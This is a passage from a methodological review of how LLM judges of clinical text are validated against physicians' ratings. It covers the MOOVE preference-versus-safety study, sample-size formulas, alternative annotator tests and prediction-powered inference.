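GPT-5.1 agreed with the physicians slightly less than the physicians agreed with each other, mainly because it was stricter. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups of physicians marked 51.0% and 54.3%. The absolute scores it gives models are therefore too low by the physicians' standard. The models' ranking is less affected, since GPT-5.1 and the trained grader agreed on four of the top five.

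The trained grader may not reach 0.826 on new cases. Different models wrote its training and test answers, but apparently for the same 250 cases, so the grader could have learned in training how physicians interpreted the criteria used to test it.

ClinConsensus also shows that a high rubric score isn't the same as a good doctor's answer. Physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases, and other physicians found that these met only 34% of the criteria. The 11 models met 40% to 52%, even with the stricter grader. A practicing doctor writes what the patient needs and leaves out much of a 30-item checklist, while models tend to write long answers that mention more of it.

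### The perioperative judge

The judge with the highest agreement used a much simpler scheme. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* tested this judge on 1,285 exchanges between 112 Mayo Clinic patients and a chatbot that answers questions about surgery. The judge first decided whether the chatbot should answer the question, then whether the chatbot had handled it properly. These two decisions produce four labels, and the judge's labels agreed with the physicians' with a kappa of 0.852.

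The judge had several advantages. Its prompt contained the physicians' definitions, rules for borderline cases and examples. It also received excerpts from approved patient guidance, which covered details such as how long a patient should fast. The team refined the prompt on 132 simulated questions and didn't change it for the real ones. Two physicians labeled each exchange independently and settled disagreements between themselves or with a third, so the judge, like the Japanese graders, was compared with a consensus.

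The judge accepted 35 of the 357 responses that the physicians considered wrong, or about 10%. It rejected 50 of the 928 that they considered right. Half of those 50 were relevant but didn't answer the precise question, such as when a patient could resume an activity. A clinic could tolerate the 50 rejections more easily than the 35 missed errors.

The chatbot and the judge both ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, so they may make some of the same mistakes. For example, the chatbot could wrongly list a drug as safe before surgery, and the judge could approve that advice because of the same error in the model. The excerpts reduce this risk only when they cover the question.

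### When rubric grading agrees well

| Judge | Task | Agreement | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perioperative judge | Choose one of four labels | Kappa 0.85 | Physicians' consensus |
| JHealthBench-L, best grader | Criterion met or not | Kappa 0.70, macro F1 0.85 | Physicians' consensus |
| PDSQI-9, o3-mini | Score nine attributes | Alpha 0.68 | Median of up to seven physicians |
| ClinConsensus, GPT-5.1 | Criterion met or not | Macro F1 0.76 | Two groups' separate labels |
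| HealthBench, GPT-4.1 | Criterion met or not | Macro F1 0.71 | Physicians' labels |

The usual explanation for such differences is that judges do best with narrow questions, explicit definitions and short texts. The perioperative judge had all three, and its developers suggest that this may partly explain its high agreement. But the studies also differ in the model, language, physicians and kind of label the judge had to match. By the estimate above, the best Japanese grader would agree with a single physician only about 75% of the time, so the type of comparison alone could explain much of the difference between JHealthBench-L and ClinConsensus.

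Comparisons within one study are better evidence, and they give some support for asking judges narrow questions. Genovese and colleagues describe a study in which five open models judged 1,080 answers to patients' questions. The models' average accuracy against the experts was 0.98 on whether an answer matched the scientific consensus, 0.68 on whether it left something out and 0.49 on empathy. The answers and judges were the same throughout, so the differences in accuracy came from the criteria. Uneven labels may explain part of these differences, since nearly all the answers may have matched the scientific consensus.

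*MedKIT* (Thede, Atri and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with cancer treatments. When GPT-4o scored whether an answer correctly compared two named treatments, its scores correlated at 0.83 with two clinicians' consensus. On open-ended treatment recommendations, the correlation was 0.64. But the clinicians also agreed less with each other on the recommendations (0.62) than on the comparisons (0.76). GPT-4o's correlation may therefore be lower because fewer open-ended answers would get the same score from everyone, rather than because the task is harder for a language model in particular.

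Several studies changed the instructions but kept the same judge, and found mixed evidence that explicit definitions help. Genovese and colleagues describe a study of 859 online counseling sessions in which detailed scoring guidelines raised the judges' average correlation with human raters by about 24%. GPT-4's correlation rose by 76% on whether counselor and client liked each other, which is hard to judge from text. In another study, guidelines and examples cut GPT-4o's average error on medical answers from 1.20 to 0.62 on a scale from 0 to 3, though the developers had refined the prompt over several rounds and compared GPT-4o's scores with only one reviewer's. In Essen, however, the experts' written rules made every judge's pointwise scores less accurate. Croxford and colleagues argue that precise definitions made their judge reliable, but they didn't test a vaguer version of PDSQI-9.

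The evidence on short texts is only correlational, and it is mixed. Croxford and colleagues tested their best judge on a second task, lists of diagnoses drawn from daily hospital notes. The typical prompt was about 1,600 words, compared with 4,800 for the PDSQI-9 summaries, yet the intraclass correlation was lower, at 0.710. The rubric and the raters also differed, so this doesn't show that longer texts are easier. Their main dataset would allow a better test of length, because its summaries cover three, four or five visits and the same physicians rated them with the same rubric.

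## The MOOVE study: clinicians' preferences against their own safety ratings

Scoring a judge by its agreement with experts assumes that the experts' judgments measure what matters. Pairwise judges are usually compared with experts' preferences, but a clinician can prefer one of two answers while considering both unsafe. In *Preferred, Not Safer*, Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' preferences with their safety ratings and concluded that preference is a poor proxy for clinical safety.

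In the MOOVE data, a model's overall preference score is a poor guide to how often it gives harmful answers. But when clinicians rated one answer in a pair as safer than the other, they nearly always chose it.

### Choices and ratings

The data come from MOOVE (Massive Open Online Validation and Evaluation), a platform where clinicians assess models' answers to medical questions. More than 736 clinicians from over 28 countries made 26,804 choices between two answers without knowing which of 13 models had written each. They also gave more than 376,000 ratings on separate criteria, including harmlessness and accuracy.

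The ratings run from −2 (dangerous or seriously misleading) to +2. Elhassan and colleagues count −1 and −2 as failures. An answer rated −1 could mislead or leaves out something important, so not every failure would injure a patient.

### The Bradley–Terry score

To turn the choices into a ranking, the study used the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each language model a score *s* and assumes that the chance of A beating B depends only on the gap between their scores:

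P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*s*_A − *s*_B)))

Two models with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being preferred, and a model that scores 1.1 higher than another has a 75% chance. A computer finds the scores that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose clinicians prefer A to B in 75 of 100 comparisons, and B to C in 75 of 100. Both gaps are then 1.1, so A scores 2.2 higher than C and should be preferred 90% of the time, even if nobody has compared the two.

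Adding the same number to every score does not change these predictions, so the scores only show how the models compare with one another. If all the models became equally more dangerous, their scores could stay the same.

The scores also depend on the questions. *MedArena* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,571 preferences from clinicians who typed in their own questions and compared two models' answers. GPT-4o ranked above Gemini 2.0 Flash in MedArena but below it in MOOVE, where the scores imply that Gemini 2.0 Flash would win 72% of comparisons between the two.

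### Preference scores and failure rates

| Model | Preference score | Harmlessness failures | Accuracy failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | 0.82 | 18.0% | 18.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.73 | 7.2% | 5.1% |
| DeepSeek Chat | 0.41 | 5.0% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5 | 0.33 | 14.5% | 12.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.23 | 14.9% | 26.3% |
| Pixtral Large | 0.15 | 15.7% | 30.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.02 | 15.6% | 37.5% |
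| MedGemma 27B | 0.01 | 9.2% | 6.3% |
| QwenVL Max | −0.08 | 17.7% | 42.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Meditron | −0.25 | 14.8% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.53 | 6.8% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4o | −0.70 | 15.7% | 35.4% |

The most preferred model, GPT-OSS, also had the highest harmlessness failure rate. Elhassan and colleagues contrast its 18.0% with the 7.2% of "a more conservative model". That model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, was the second most preferred. The preference scores imply that GPT-OSS would win only 52% of comparisons between the two, and the scores' confidence intervals overlap. Two almost equally preferred models can therefore have very different failure rates, but this example doesn't show that clinicians clearly favored the riskier one.

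Across the 12 models in the table, the correlation between preference score and harmlessness failure rate is −0.06, and the rank correlation is the same. The correlation between preference score and accuracy failure rate is −0.17. Twelve models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship in either direction, since the 95% interval for the harmlessness correlation runs from about −0.6 to 0.5.

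A chart in the same paper gives a very different correlation between preference and harmlessness failures, −0.61, with a rank correlation of −0.64. The meaning of the negative sign depends on how preference was coded. If the calculation used preference scores, preferred models failed less often, which would undermine the paper's argument. If it used rank positions, with 1 for the most preferred model, they failed more often. Neither reading fits the table, which omits one of the 13 models, but including that model could bring the rank correlation no lower than −0.26.

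The chart may be left over from an older version of the data, though this is only a guess. The paper's text mentions highly preferred models with negative average ratings for harmlessness and accuracy, but in the table every harmlessness average is positive, and the only negative accuracy average belongs to QwenVL Max, in ninth place. *I Can't Believe It's Not Safer*, an earlier workshop version of the study, used 18,685 choices instead of 26,804. Until the team explains the −0.61, it isn't reliable enough to quote. The paper also gives harmlessness failure rates of 22% on shorter questions and 37% on longer ones, although no model in the table is above 18%.

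### Different models, different questions

The failure rates aren't a fair comparison of the models because, as Elhassan and colleagues acknowledge, clinicians didn't rate them all on the same questions. Which questions a model got matters a great deal, since 0.5% of endocrinology answers failed on harmlessness or accuracy, compared with 89.9% of answers about ECGs (recordings of the heart's electrical activity).

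Suppose model A fails on 5% of routine questions and 40% of ECGs, while model B fails on 10% and 50%. If A gets equal numbers of each and B gets only routine questions, A's overall failure rate is 22.5% and B's is 10%, even though A is safer on both types of question. Clinicians who compared the two models' answers to the same question would be right to prefer A. Preference can therefore follow safety closely within pairs even when the two are uncorrelated across models.

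GPT-OSS wasn't tested on images, so ECGs don't explain its 18%, though its text questions may have been harder than other models'. The zeros in the accuracy column are also unreliable. The 95% interval for Llama 3.3's average accuracy extends to 2.32, above the scale's maximum of 2, which suggests that the model had very few accuracy ratings.

### Less safe and no safer

Comparing ratings within each pair avoids differences between questions, because the same clinician rated both answers to the same question. The study calculated two rates from the 5,168 pairs that had the necessary ratings. The safety contradiction rate is the share of choices in which the clinician rated the chosen answer less safe than the rejected one. The safety non-informativeness rate also includes ties.

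For harmlessness, the contradiction rate was 4.0% and the non-informativeness rate was 46.0%. The difference between the two rates gives the share of ties.

| Rating of the chosen answer | Harmlessness | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Lower than the rejected answer's | 4.0% | 2.1% |
| The same | 42.0% | 36.9% |
| Higher | 54.0% | 61.0% |

Nearly all of the 46% were ties. When the harmlessness ratings differed, clinicians chose the safer answer 93% of the time (54 out of 58), and when the accuracy ratings differed, they chose the more accurate answer 97% of the time. These results are hard to reconcile with the claim that preference is a poor proxy for safety, at least for choosing between two answers to the same question.

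If both answers tied at +2, the clinician could reasonably pick the clearer one. If they tied at −2, the choice still produced a winner, although neither answer should reach a patient. The published rates combine these cases. MedArena let clinicians answer "neither", which can flag some of the pairs in which both answers were bad.

The 93% may be too high, because the clinicians who made the choices also gave the ratings, and people may rate an answer more generously once they prefer it. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports signs of this in crowdworkers. They were more likely to mark an answer as factually wrong when it belonged to a different question, though they were told to judge the facts independently of the question. They also missed more factual errors when the answer sounded assertive.

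MOOVE's clinicians agreed only moderately with each other on harmlessness and less on accuracy, so their safety ratings are an imperfect standard too, even though clinicians should be harder to mislead about medicine. Having one group of clinicians choose between the answers and another group rate them would show how much of the 93% comes from first impressions.

### What explained the choices

Elhassan and colleagues also tried to predict the choices from different groups of features. They measured the fit with McFadden's pseudo-R², which is 0 for a prediction no better than a coin toss and 1 for a perfect one.

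| Differences between the two answers | Pseudo-R² |
|---|---|
| Accuracy and harmlessness ratings | 0.551 |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 |
| Refusals and advice to seek further care | 0.0002 |
| All of these | 0.731 |

The paper calls the second group "surface" features and reports that they explained slightly more of the choices than safety did. The label is misleading, because clarity and completeness are clinicians' own ratings. For example, an answer about chest pain that leaves out a warning sign is both incomplete and unsafe.

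The safety ratings and the surface features also overlap heavily. Their separate figures add up to 1.14, but all the features together reach only 0.73, so about 0.41 is shared. Adding the surface features to the safety ratings improves the fit by 0.18, while adding the safety ratings to the surface features improves it by 0.14. This difference is small, and without a separate result for length, it can't show that clinicians were rewarding long answers.

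The chosen answers tended to be longer in both MOOVE and MedArena. Wu and colleagues tested whether this affected their ranking by adding length and formatting to the Bradley–Terry model, so that a choice could depend on style as well as the models' scores. After this adjustment, length had no clear effect, but bold text made an answer more likely to win. The scores with and without the adjustment correlated at 0.96, although the top model dropped to third. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) found that the same kind of adjustment changed the ranking on Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote.

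MedArena's timing data suggest how style could influence even an expert. Clinicians spent a median of 55 seconds on each comparison, but a typical pair of answers had about 8,200 characters, or roughly 1,300 words, which takes around five minutes to read carefully. Although they could start reading while the answers were still appearing, many must have skimmed, and when skimming, it is easier to notice formatting such as bold text than an error such as a wrong dose.

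### Reversing votes that contradict safety

As a remedy, Elhassan and colleagues propose a "safety-adjusted" ranking. If a clinician chose answer A but rated B higher on harmlessness or accuracy, they count the vote for B, then recalculate the Bradley–Terry scores. They report that this moves several of the more conservative models up the ranking.

The rule treats a clinician's safety rating as correct whenever it conflicts with their choice, so the new ranking will tend to agree better with the ratings even if the ratings are wrong. That may be a reasonable policy for a hospital that puts safety first, but it isn't evidence that the new ranking is more reliable. A better test would be whether the ranking predicts which models other clinicians find unsafe on new questions.

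The rule also fails when the two criteria conflict. Suppose A has +2 for harmlessness and 0 for accuracy, while B has +1 for both. The rule then records the opposite of whatever the clinician chooses. A choice of A becomes a vote for B because B is more accurate, and a choice of B becomes a vote for A because A is more harmless.

Such conflicts are probably rare, since the contradiction rates imply the rule reverses only 4% to 6% of votes in the 5,168 pairs. That can be enough to reorder models with nearly equal scores, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and MedGemma. But the rule doesn't change ties, even when both answers are dangerous. The paper also recommends publishing failure rates separately, which is simpler and does reveal those answers.

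### The case for preference

Safety ratings alone would be a poor target. A model that told doctors to consult a specialist about every insulin dose would rarely cause harm, but it would be little use to them. An overall preference can also reflect usefulness and problems that a rubric doesn't list, which is why Ostmeier and colleagues collected radiologists' preferences as well as error counts. In CheXalign, for example, radiologists rejected the repetitive reports that GREEN's error count had ranked first.

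Some stylistic qualities also affect how useful an answer is, because a patient who misunderstands a correct instruction can still take the wrong dose. Among the MedArena clinicians who explained their choices, presentation and clarity accounted for 60% of the reasons on questions about communicating with patients.

Experts may also agree more on preferences than on errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025), three physicians compared answers by ChatGPT 3.5 and by hospital physicians to 70 real questions about drug treatment. Their agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.94 on which answer was better but only 0.49 on whether an answer contained a factual error. The three found errors in 33%, 46% and 56% of ChatGPT's answers, so a judge's measured accuracy at finding errors would depend heavily on which physician's labels were used.

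But this comparison was easy. The evaluators chose the physicians' answer in 207 of 210 cases, and they could almost always tell which answer came from ChatGPT. In GREEN's preference test, where one model wrote both reports in each pair, the two radiologists seem to have agreed on only about half the pairs. Clinicians' preferences are a reliable target for a judge when one text is much better, but developers need a judge least in those cases.

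### A judge that agrees perfectly with preference

A judge that reproduced every clinician's choice in MOOVE's 5,168 pairs would pick the safer answer in 540 of every 1,000 comparisons, an equally safe one in 420 and a less safe one in 40. This might be good enough for choosing between two drafts that a clinician will check.

A pairwise judge that matched the clinicians' preferences would not be good enough for deciding whether to release a model, because it would rank GPT-OSS first, as they did, without showing that 18% of GPT-OSS's harmlessness ratings were failures. To catch such failures, the judge would also have to answer a separate question about each text, such as whether it contains a dangerous error. RadPref's ratings from 1 to 5 provide such an absolute standard for radiology reports.

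Training a model on the judge's choices would be even riskier. Direct preference optimization would reinforce the chosen answer even if both answers were dangerous. It could also exaggerate differences in length, as it seems to have done in CheXalign. Hosking and colleagues found preliminary evidence of a similar effect in Llama 2, which was trained on human preferences and sounded more assertive than other models whose answers people rated equally good.

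CHUV, the university hospital in Lausanne, used more than 12,500 expert evaluations from its own version of MOOVE to align and assess a medical model with 70 billion parameters. The hospital reports improvements in safety and clarity. MOOVE collects safety ratings separately from preferences, so a developer can leave out pairs in which both answers failed on safety, which preferences alone wouldn't reveal.

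## How to validate an evaluator against expert ratings

Validation has to start from what the evaluator is for. A judge that perfectly reproduced the clinicians' preferences in MOOVE would be good at choosing between two answers, but it couldn't flag pairs in which both were dangerous. Most of the steps below guard against a problem that affected an earlier test.

### The steps in order

1. Name the decision that the score will support. A hospital that is choosing between two report generators needs to know which is better on average. A hospital that screens patient letters needs to know how many dangerous errors get through.

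2. Sample texts at random from the setting where the evaluator will work, with the same kind of document, language and text generators. ReXVal contained only real radiologists' reports, so it couldn't reveal how GREEN would score repetitive ones. If serious errors are rare, the team can add extra faulty texts but should leave them out when it calculates overall rates.

3. Have at least three experts rate every text independently, without knowing who wrote it or what the judge decided. If only two experts rate a text and they disagree, there is no majority, and nobody can tell which of them is the unusual one.

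4. Give the experts and the judge the same evidence and the same answer options, including ties. In GREEN's preference test, only GPT-4 could answer "equal", which makes its 23% hard to interpret.

5. Freeze the prompt, the model version and the rule for ties before anyone looks at the test set. Each change made after seeing the results fits the evaluator more closely to those particular texts. Any examples in the prompt must also come from other texts.

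6. Run every pair in both orders to detect position bias, and repeat the whole test with several random seeds.

Repeated runs of the same judge can differ a good deal. Pakull and colleagues ran each judge three times in the Essen audit. On the patient letters, the average disagreement between runs was 6.5% for the most consistent judge and 10.3% for the least consistent. The least consistent was the Qwen judge that had found the most errors, although it was one of the two most consistent in the other two formats. A team therefore has to measure consistency in the format it plans to use.

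### What to report

The first step is to measure how often experts agree with each other on the same items, because the judge's results mean little without that baseline. For example, a judge that matches the expert panel on 75% of pairs is weak if a single expert matches the rest of the panel on 90%, but about as good as an expert if that figure is also 75%.

For pairwise comparison, the tie rate and the accuracy on decided pairs should be reported together. Suppose experts name a winner in 300 pairs. One judge never declares a tie and gets 210 right, or 70%. Another declares 150 ties and gets 120 of the other 150 pairs right, so its accuracy is 80% on the pairs it decides but 40% overall. The second judge is more useful if a clinician can review the ties. Otherwise, the first is more useful.

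Breaking results down by criterion can show that a judge is too lenient on one and too strict on another. Breaking them down by level of expert consensus separates clear mistakes from close calls. Pakull and colleagues used three levels of agreement: up to 60% of experts, more than 60%, and all of them. They point out that clinicians are most likely to defer to a judge on the unanimous items. With three experts and a yes-or-no question, the only possible levels are 67% and 100%, so a finer breakdown needs more experts.

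A validation study should report missed serious errors separately, because overall agreement can be high even if the judge misses all of them. Someone should also read the missed cases, since five wrong doses of the same drug may need a different remedy from five unrelated mistakes.

The last figure is the share of decisions that would change if the judge replaced the experts, and it also needs a human baseline. In Essen, the judge changed 41.7% of pairwise winners. In the audit's benchmark, a single expert matched the majority 91% of the time, so one expert would have changed about 9%. The 91% may be slightly too high, because the expert's own vote may have counted toward the majority.

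### How many texts are enough

The formula used earlier for GREEN's preference test gives these margins of error. They assume an accuracy of 50%, where the margin is largest.

| Pairs | Margin of error at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 50 | 14 points either way |
| 100 | 10 points |
| 200 | 7 points |
| 384 | 5 points |

Larger samples take a lot of expert time. Physicians in the study by Croxford and colleagues needed 10 minutes per summary. At that rate, three experts who each rated 384 summaries would spend 192 hours in total. The team also needs extra pairs to allow for ties. If the experts call 30% of pairs equal, the team needs about 550 pairs to get 384 with a winner.

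Several ratings of the same pair don't count as independent observations. The Essen judge's 41.7% came from 175 decisions, made by judging 35 pairs of summaries on five criteria each. If all 175 decisions were independent, the margin of error would be about 7 points. The published interval extends about 16 points either way, roughly what 38 independent decisions would give, so using five criteria per pair added little precision.

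Comparing two evaluators takes more data than measuring one. The usual target is 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that really exists. If each evaluator judges its own separate sample, the number of pairs needed for each is

7.85 × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The constant 7.85 comes from the 95% confidence level and 80% power. The GREEN score's accuracy was 0.62 with its own counts and 0.68 with GPT-4's. To detect this difference, the formula gives about 990 pairs per evaluator.

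A paired test, in which both evaluators judge the same pairs, needs far fewer. Only the pairs on which exactly one of them is right can separate them. If *D* is the share of such pairs and *d* is the difference in accuracy, the number needed is about

7.85 × (*D* − *d*²) / *d*²

Detecting a difference of 0.06 in two evaluators' accuracy takes about 430 pairs if their verdicts differ on 20% of them. The verdicts would then differ on 86 pairs, with the better evaluator right on about 56 and the other on 30. About 210 pairs are enough if the verdicts differ on 10% of them, and about 860 are needed if they differ on 40%. GREEN's preference test probably had about 53 pairs.

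A judge's miss rate can be measured only on texts that contain errors. Essen's patient letters had 710 sections, but the interval for the best judge's miss rate still ran from 5% to 18%. As a rule of thumb, if a judge catches all *n* errors in a test, its true miss rate could still be as high as 3/*n*. Catching all 30 errors can therefore rule out a miss rate above 10%, and catching all 300 can rule out one above 1%. If 5% of letters are faulty, a random sample would need 6,000 letters to contain 300 faulty ones, so a team may have to add faulty letters to the sample.

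### The alternative annotator test

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a direct test of whether a judge could replace a member of an expert panel, which the judge's agreement with the panel doesn't show. The test leaves out one expert at a time and compares both that expert's ratings and the judge's with those of the remaining experts, so it needs at least three experts.

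Suppose two radiologists call an error significant, a third calls it insignificant, and the judge calls it significant. If we leave out the third radiologist, the judge matches both of the others and the third matches neither, so the judge does better. If we leave out the first, the judge and the first radiologist each match one of the remaining two, so they tie, and a tie counts as a success for both.

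The judge's advantage probability is the share of texts on which it does at least as well as the left-out expert, and the expert's is calculated the same way against the judge. The judge beats the expert if its probability is significantly higher than the expert's minus a margin, where the margin represents the money and effort saved by using the judge. The judge passes if it beats at least half of the experts after a correction for running several tests.

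Calderon and colleagues recommend 50 to 100 texts. They used a margin of 0.2 for experts and 0.1 for crowdworkers. Their results across six models and ten datasets depended heavily on the task. The models passed on questions about color in images of skin lesions but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. None passed on pairs of chatbot conversations from MT-Bench when given a basic prompt.

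The margin of 0.2 is too wide for safety checks. In the earlier example, the judge passes all 100 patient letters, although experts fail ten of them. If three experts agree on every letter, the judge does at least as well as each expert on 90% of letters, and each expert does at least as well as the judge on 100%. The gap of 0.10 is well inside the margin, so the judge passes the test without finding any of the bad letters. With a margin of 0.1 it would fail. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version of the test for unbalanced labels, which is the better choice when testing for rare errors.

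A judge can pass validation because the experts' judgments are poor, so studies should report who the experts were and how well they agreed with each other.

The original test requires the same experts to rate every text, which clinicians may not have time for. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes this requirement. It repeatedly draws three expert ratings per text, replaces a random one with the judge's rating, and recalculates the panel's agreement. A team could therefore divide the 384 summaries among nine experts, who would each spend about 21 hours on them.

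The judge passes if it is statistically clear that the mixed panel disagrees at most 10% more than the human one. If the experts' agreement is 0.60, their disagreement is 0.40, so the mixed panel's agreement has to stay above 0.56. The judge supplies only one of the three ratings, so its agreement with the experts could be as low as about 0.54. The judge that passes every letter would fail this test, because when the experts agree perfectly, the mixed panel has to agree perfectly too.

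Omar and colleagues tested 18 models on 20 datasets. With a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, the models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset. With the best of up to five prompting methods for each combination, they passed in 95. The second figure is probably a little too high, because the researchers chose each prompt using the same items they used to measure the result. On one image dataset with known correct answers, eight of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as the average person passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did.

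In simulations with 100 items, the test accepted 88% of the judges that were better than the humans and fewer than 5% of those that were worse. But random answers can pass when the human raters hardly agree, so Omar and colleagues recommend the test only if the humans' chance-corrected agreement is at least 0.2. Most of their datasets of preferences between generated outputs fell below that level. GREEN's preference test would also fall below it, since two radiologists who agree on 53% of pairs have a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.06.

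### When experts can reasonably disagree

Experts sometimes disagree because the question they are rating is ambiguous. The ClinConsensus physicians, for example, disagreed about answers that only implied what a criterion asked for. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues, 2025) calls this rating indeterminacy and shows that it can lead a team to choose the wrong judge.

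Agreement with experts can be misleading when raters must pick one rating for an ambiguous case. Suppose that for 30 of 100 answers, a criterion could reasonably be rated "met" or "not met". The experts mark all 30 as "met". Judge A marks them as "not met", though it would also accept "met" if it could give both ratings. It agrees with the experts on the other 70, so its measured agreement is 70%. Judge B matches the experts on the ambiguous answers but gets 20 of the clear ones wrong, so its agreement is 80%. Judge B scores higher, even though it is the only one that makes real mistakes.

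Guerdan and colleagues recommend letting raters select every answer they consider reasonable. If 80% of experts accept "met" and 50% accept "not met", the judge should accept them about 80% and 50% of the time. Adding a "maybe" option also works if raters are told to use it whenever they consider both answers reasonable. If raters must choose either "met" or "not met", we can't determine how often they considered both reasonable, no matter how many ratings we collect.

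In experiments with 11 rating tasks and eight commercial models, the choice of rating method sometimes greatly changed how the models ranked as judges. On a toxicity task, Mistral Small was the best judge when raters could select several answers but came seventh when they had to pick one. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came first under forced choice, but its decisions were 30% less consistent with human raters' decisions than Mistral Small's were. The tasks covered general qualities such as toxicity, relevance and factuality, so the effect may differ in size for clinical text.

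Ratings of this kind also let the people who use the scores set their own threshold. A hospital that screens patient letters could hold back any letter that a fifth of the experts might reasonably call faulty, while a developer comparing two models might set the threshold at half.

A tie in a pairwise comparison can be ambiguous. An expert might choose it because two reports are equally good, or because one is better at avoiding omissions and the other at avoiding invented findings. The instructions should specify which of these counts as a tie. Experts may also disagree because some of them missed an error. A tenfold overdose is still an error if two of three experts overlook it, so a team should discuss disagreements about facts before treating them as matters of interpretation.

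### Combining a few expert labels with many judge scores

A judge that isn't good enough to replace the experts can still make their ratings go further. Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, uses a small set of expert labels to correct an average based on many judge scores. *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?* (2026) gives the estimate in this form:

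estimate = λ × (judge's average on the unlabeled texts) + average of (expert label − λ × judge's score) on the labeled texts

Here λ controls how much weight the judge gets. If λ is 0, only the expert labels count.

Suppose a hospital wants to know what share of its patient letters contain a serious error. The judge flags 12% of 5,000 letters. Experts read another 200 letters and find serious errors in 16 (8%). The judge flags 22 of the same 200 (11%), including 14 of the 16 letters with serious errors.

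| Method | Estimated share of faulty letters | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 12.0% | 0.9 points |
| Experts alone | 8.0% | 3.8 points |
| Combined, λ = 1 | 12 + (8 − 11) = 9.0% | 3.2 points |
| Combined, λ = 0.6 | 7.2 + (8 − 6.6) = 8.6% | 2.7 points |

The judge raises too many false alarms, so its own estimate looks precise but is too high. The combined estimate subtracts this bias. With λ at 0.6, it is as precise as an estimate from about 400 expert labels, twice the 200 that the hospital paid for. For any fixed λ, the combined estimate has no systematic error relative to the experts' labels, even if the judge is biased, but any errors in those labels carry over.

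How much expert time a judge saves depends on how closely its scores follow the experts'. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) reports that GPT-5.2 matched human preferences in 68% of 39,716 comparisons between models, excluding ties. If each side wins half the time, that is a correlation of about 0.37. Adding unlimited verdicts from such a judge to 200 human votes would then give only about the precision of 230 human votes, so a pairwise judge this weak saves very little expert time.

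The labeled texts also have to be a random sample of the same material. If experts read only the letters that the judge flagged, they never see the errors it missed, and the correction is wrong. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work applying the method to AI evaluation assumes a sampling plan that doesn't depend on earlier results, though newer versions of the method relax this assumption. The method improves only the estimated average and can't identify which of the hospital's 5,000 letters are faulty.

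### Proposed thresholds

| Threshold | Weakness |
|---|---|
| Chance-corrected agreement above 0.6 ("substantial") or 0.8 ("almost perfect") | The labels ignore the task, and Gwet's AC1 can exceed 0.8 for a judge that finds no errors |
| Agreement as high as between experts | Careless experts or vague instructions set a low bar |
| Beating at least half of the experts in the alternative annotator test | A margin of 0.2 can let through a judge that misses every rare error |
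| At most 10% more disagreement in the AltRA-Test | The limit is the same whether a mistake wastes time or harms a patient |
| A limit on changed decisions or missed errors | Someone has to choose the limit, and rare errors require large samples |

Pakull and colleagues recommend basing deployment thresholds on how many decisions would change. This is the most sensible of the options because it makes the hospital consider the consequences of each kind of mistake. The limit should apply to the unfavorable end of the confidence interval. For the best error-finder in Essen, the miss rate at that end was 18%, so a hospital that can accept at most 15% shouldn't rely on it yet. The hospital should also set its limit before it sees the results, or it may be tempted to choose one that the judge meets.

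### Testing at other hospitals

An evaluator that works at one hospital can fail at another because their radiologists write differently. In *ReXamine-Global*, Banerjee, Saenz and colleagues (2024) tested seven evaluators on 240 chest X-ray reports, 40 from each of six hospitals in different countries. The reports from Taiwan were full of abbreviations, those from the United States were long, and those from Germany were machine translations.

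GPT-4 rewrote each report in a standard style and then inserted a few errors to create a candidate. Each evaluator compared the candidate with both the original report and the rewritten one. These two reports were meant to have the same medical content, so a good evaluator should give the candidate the same score both times. Two physicians counted the errors in the candidates.

Six of the seven evaluators, including BLEU and BERTScore, gave significantly better scores at every hospital when the two reports had the same style. Each of the six also correlated negatively with the physicians' counts at one or more hospitals, so it tended to rank worse reports higher there. The exception was FineRadScore, in which GPT-4 compares two reports line by line and counts the lines that need correcting.

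| Hospital | Correlation with physicians, original reports | Correlation with physicians, rewritten reports | Errors per report, physicians | Faulty lines per report, FineRadScore with original reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | 0.56 | 0.78 | 3.48 | 4.15 |
| Lebanon | 0.59 | 0.76 | 3.15 | 3.73 |
| Taiwan | 0.51 | 0.62 | 3.60 | 4.80 |
| Saudi Arabia | 0.60 | 0.52 | 2.38 | 3.60 |
| United States | 0.43 | 0.52 | 4.05 | 4.88 |
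| Germany | 0.34 | 0.69 | 3.65 | 4.60 |

FineRadScore's correlations were positive everywhere, but its counts transferred less well between hospitals. The physicians found about a third more errors per report in the Lebanese candidates than in the Saudi ones, while FineRadScore's counts were almost the same for both. FineRadScore counts lines rather than errors, but that alone wouldn't explain why the gap between its counts and the physicians' varies so much between hospitals. A FineRadScore cutoff chosen in Lebanon would therefore be too strict in Saudi Arabia.

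Style may have had a small effect on FineRadScore too. Its count was lower for the rewritten reports at all six hospitals, by about a quarter of a line on average, but the difference wasn't significant at any of them.

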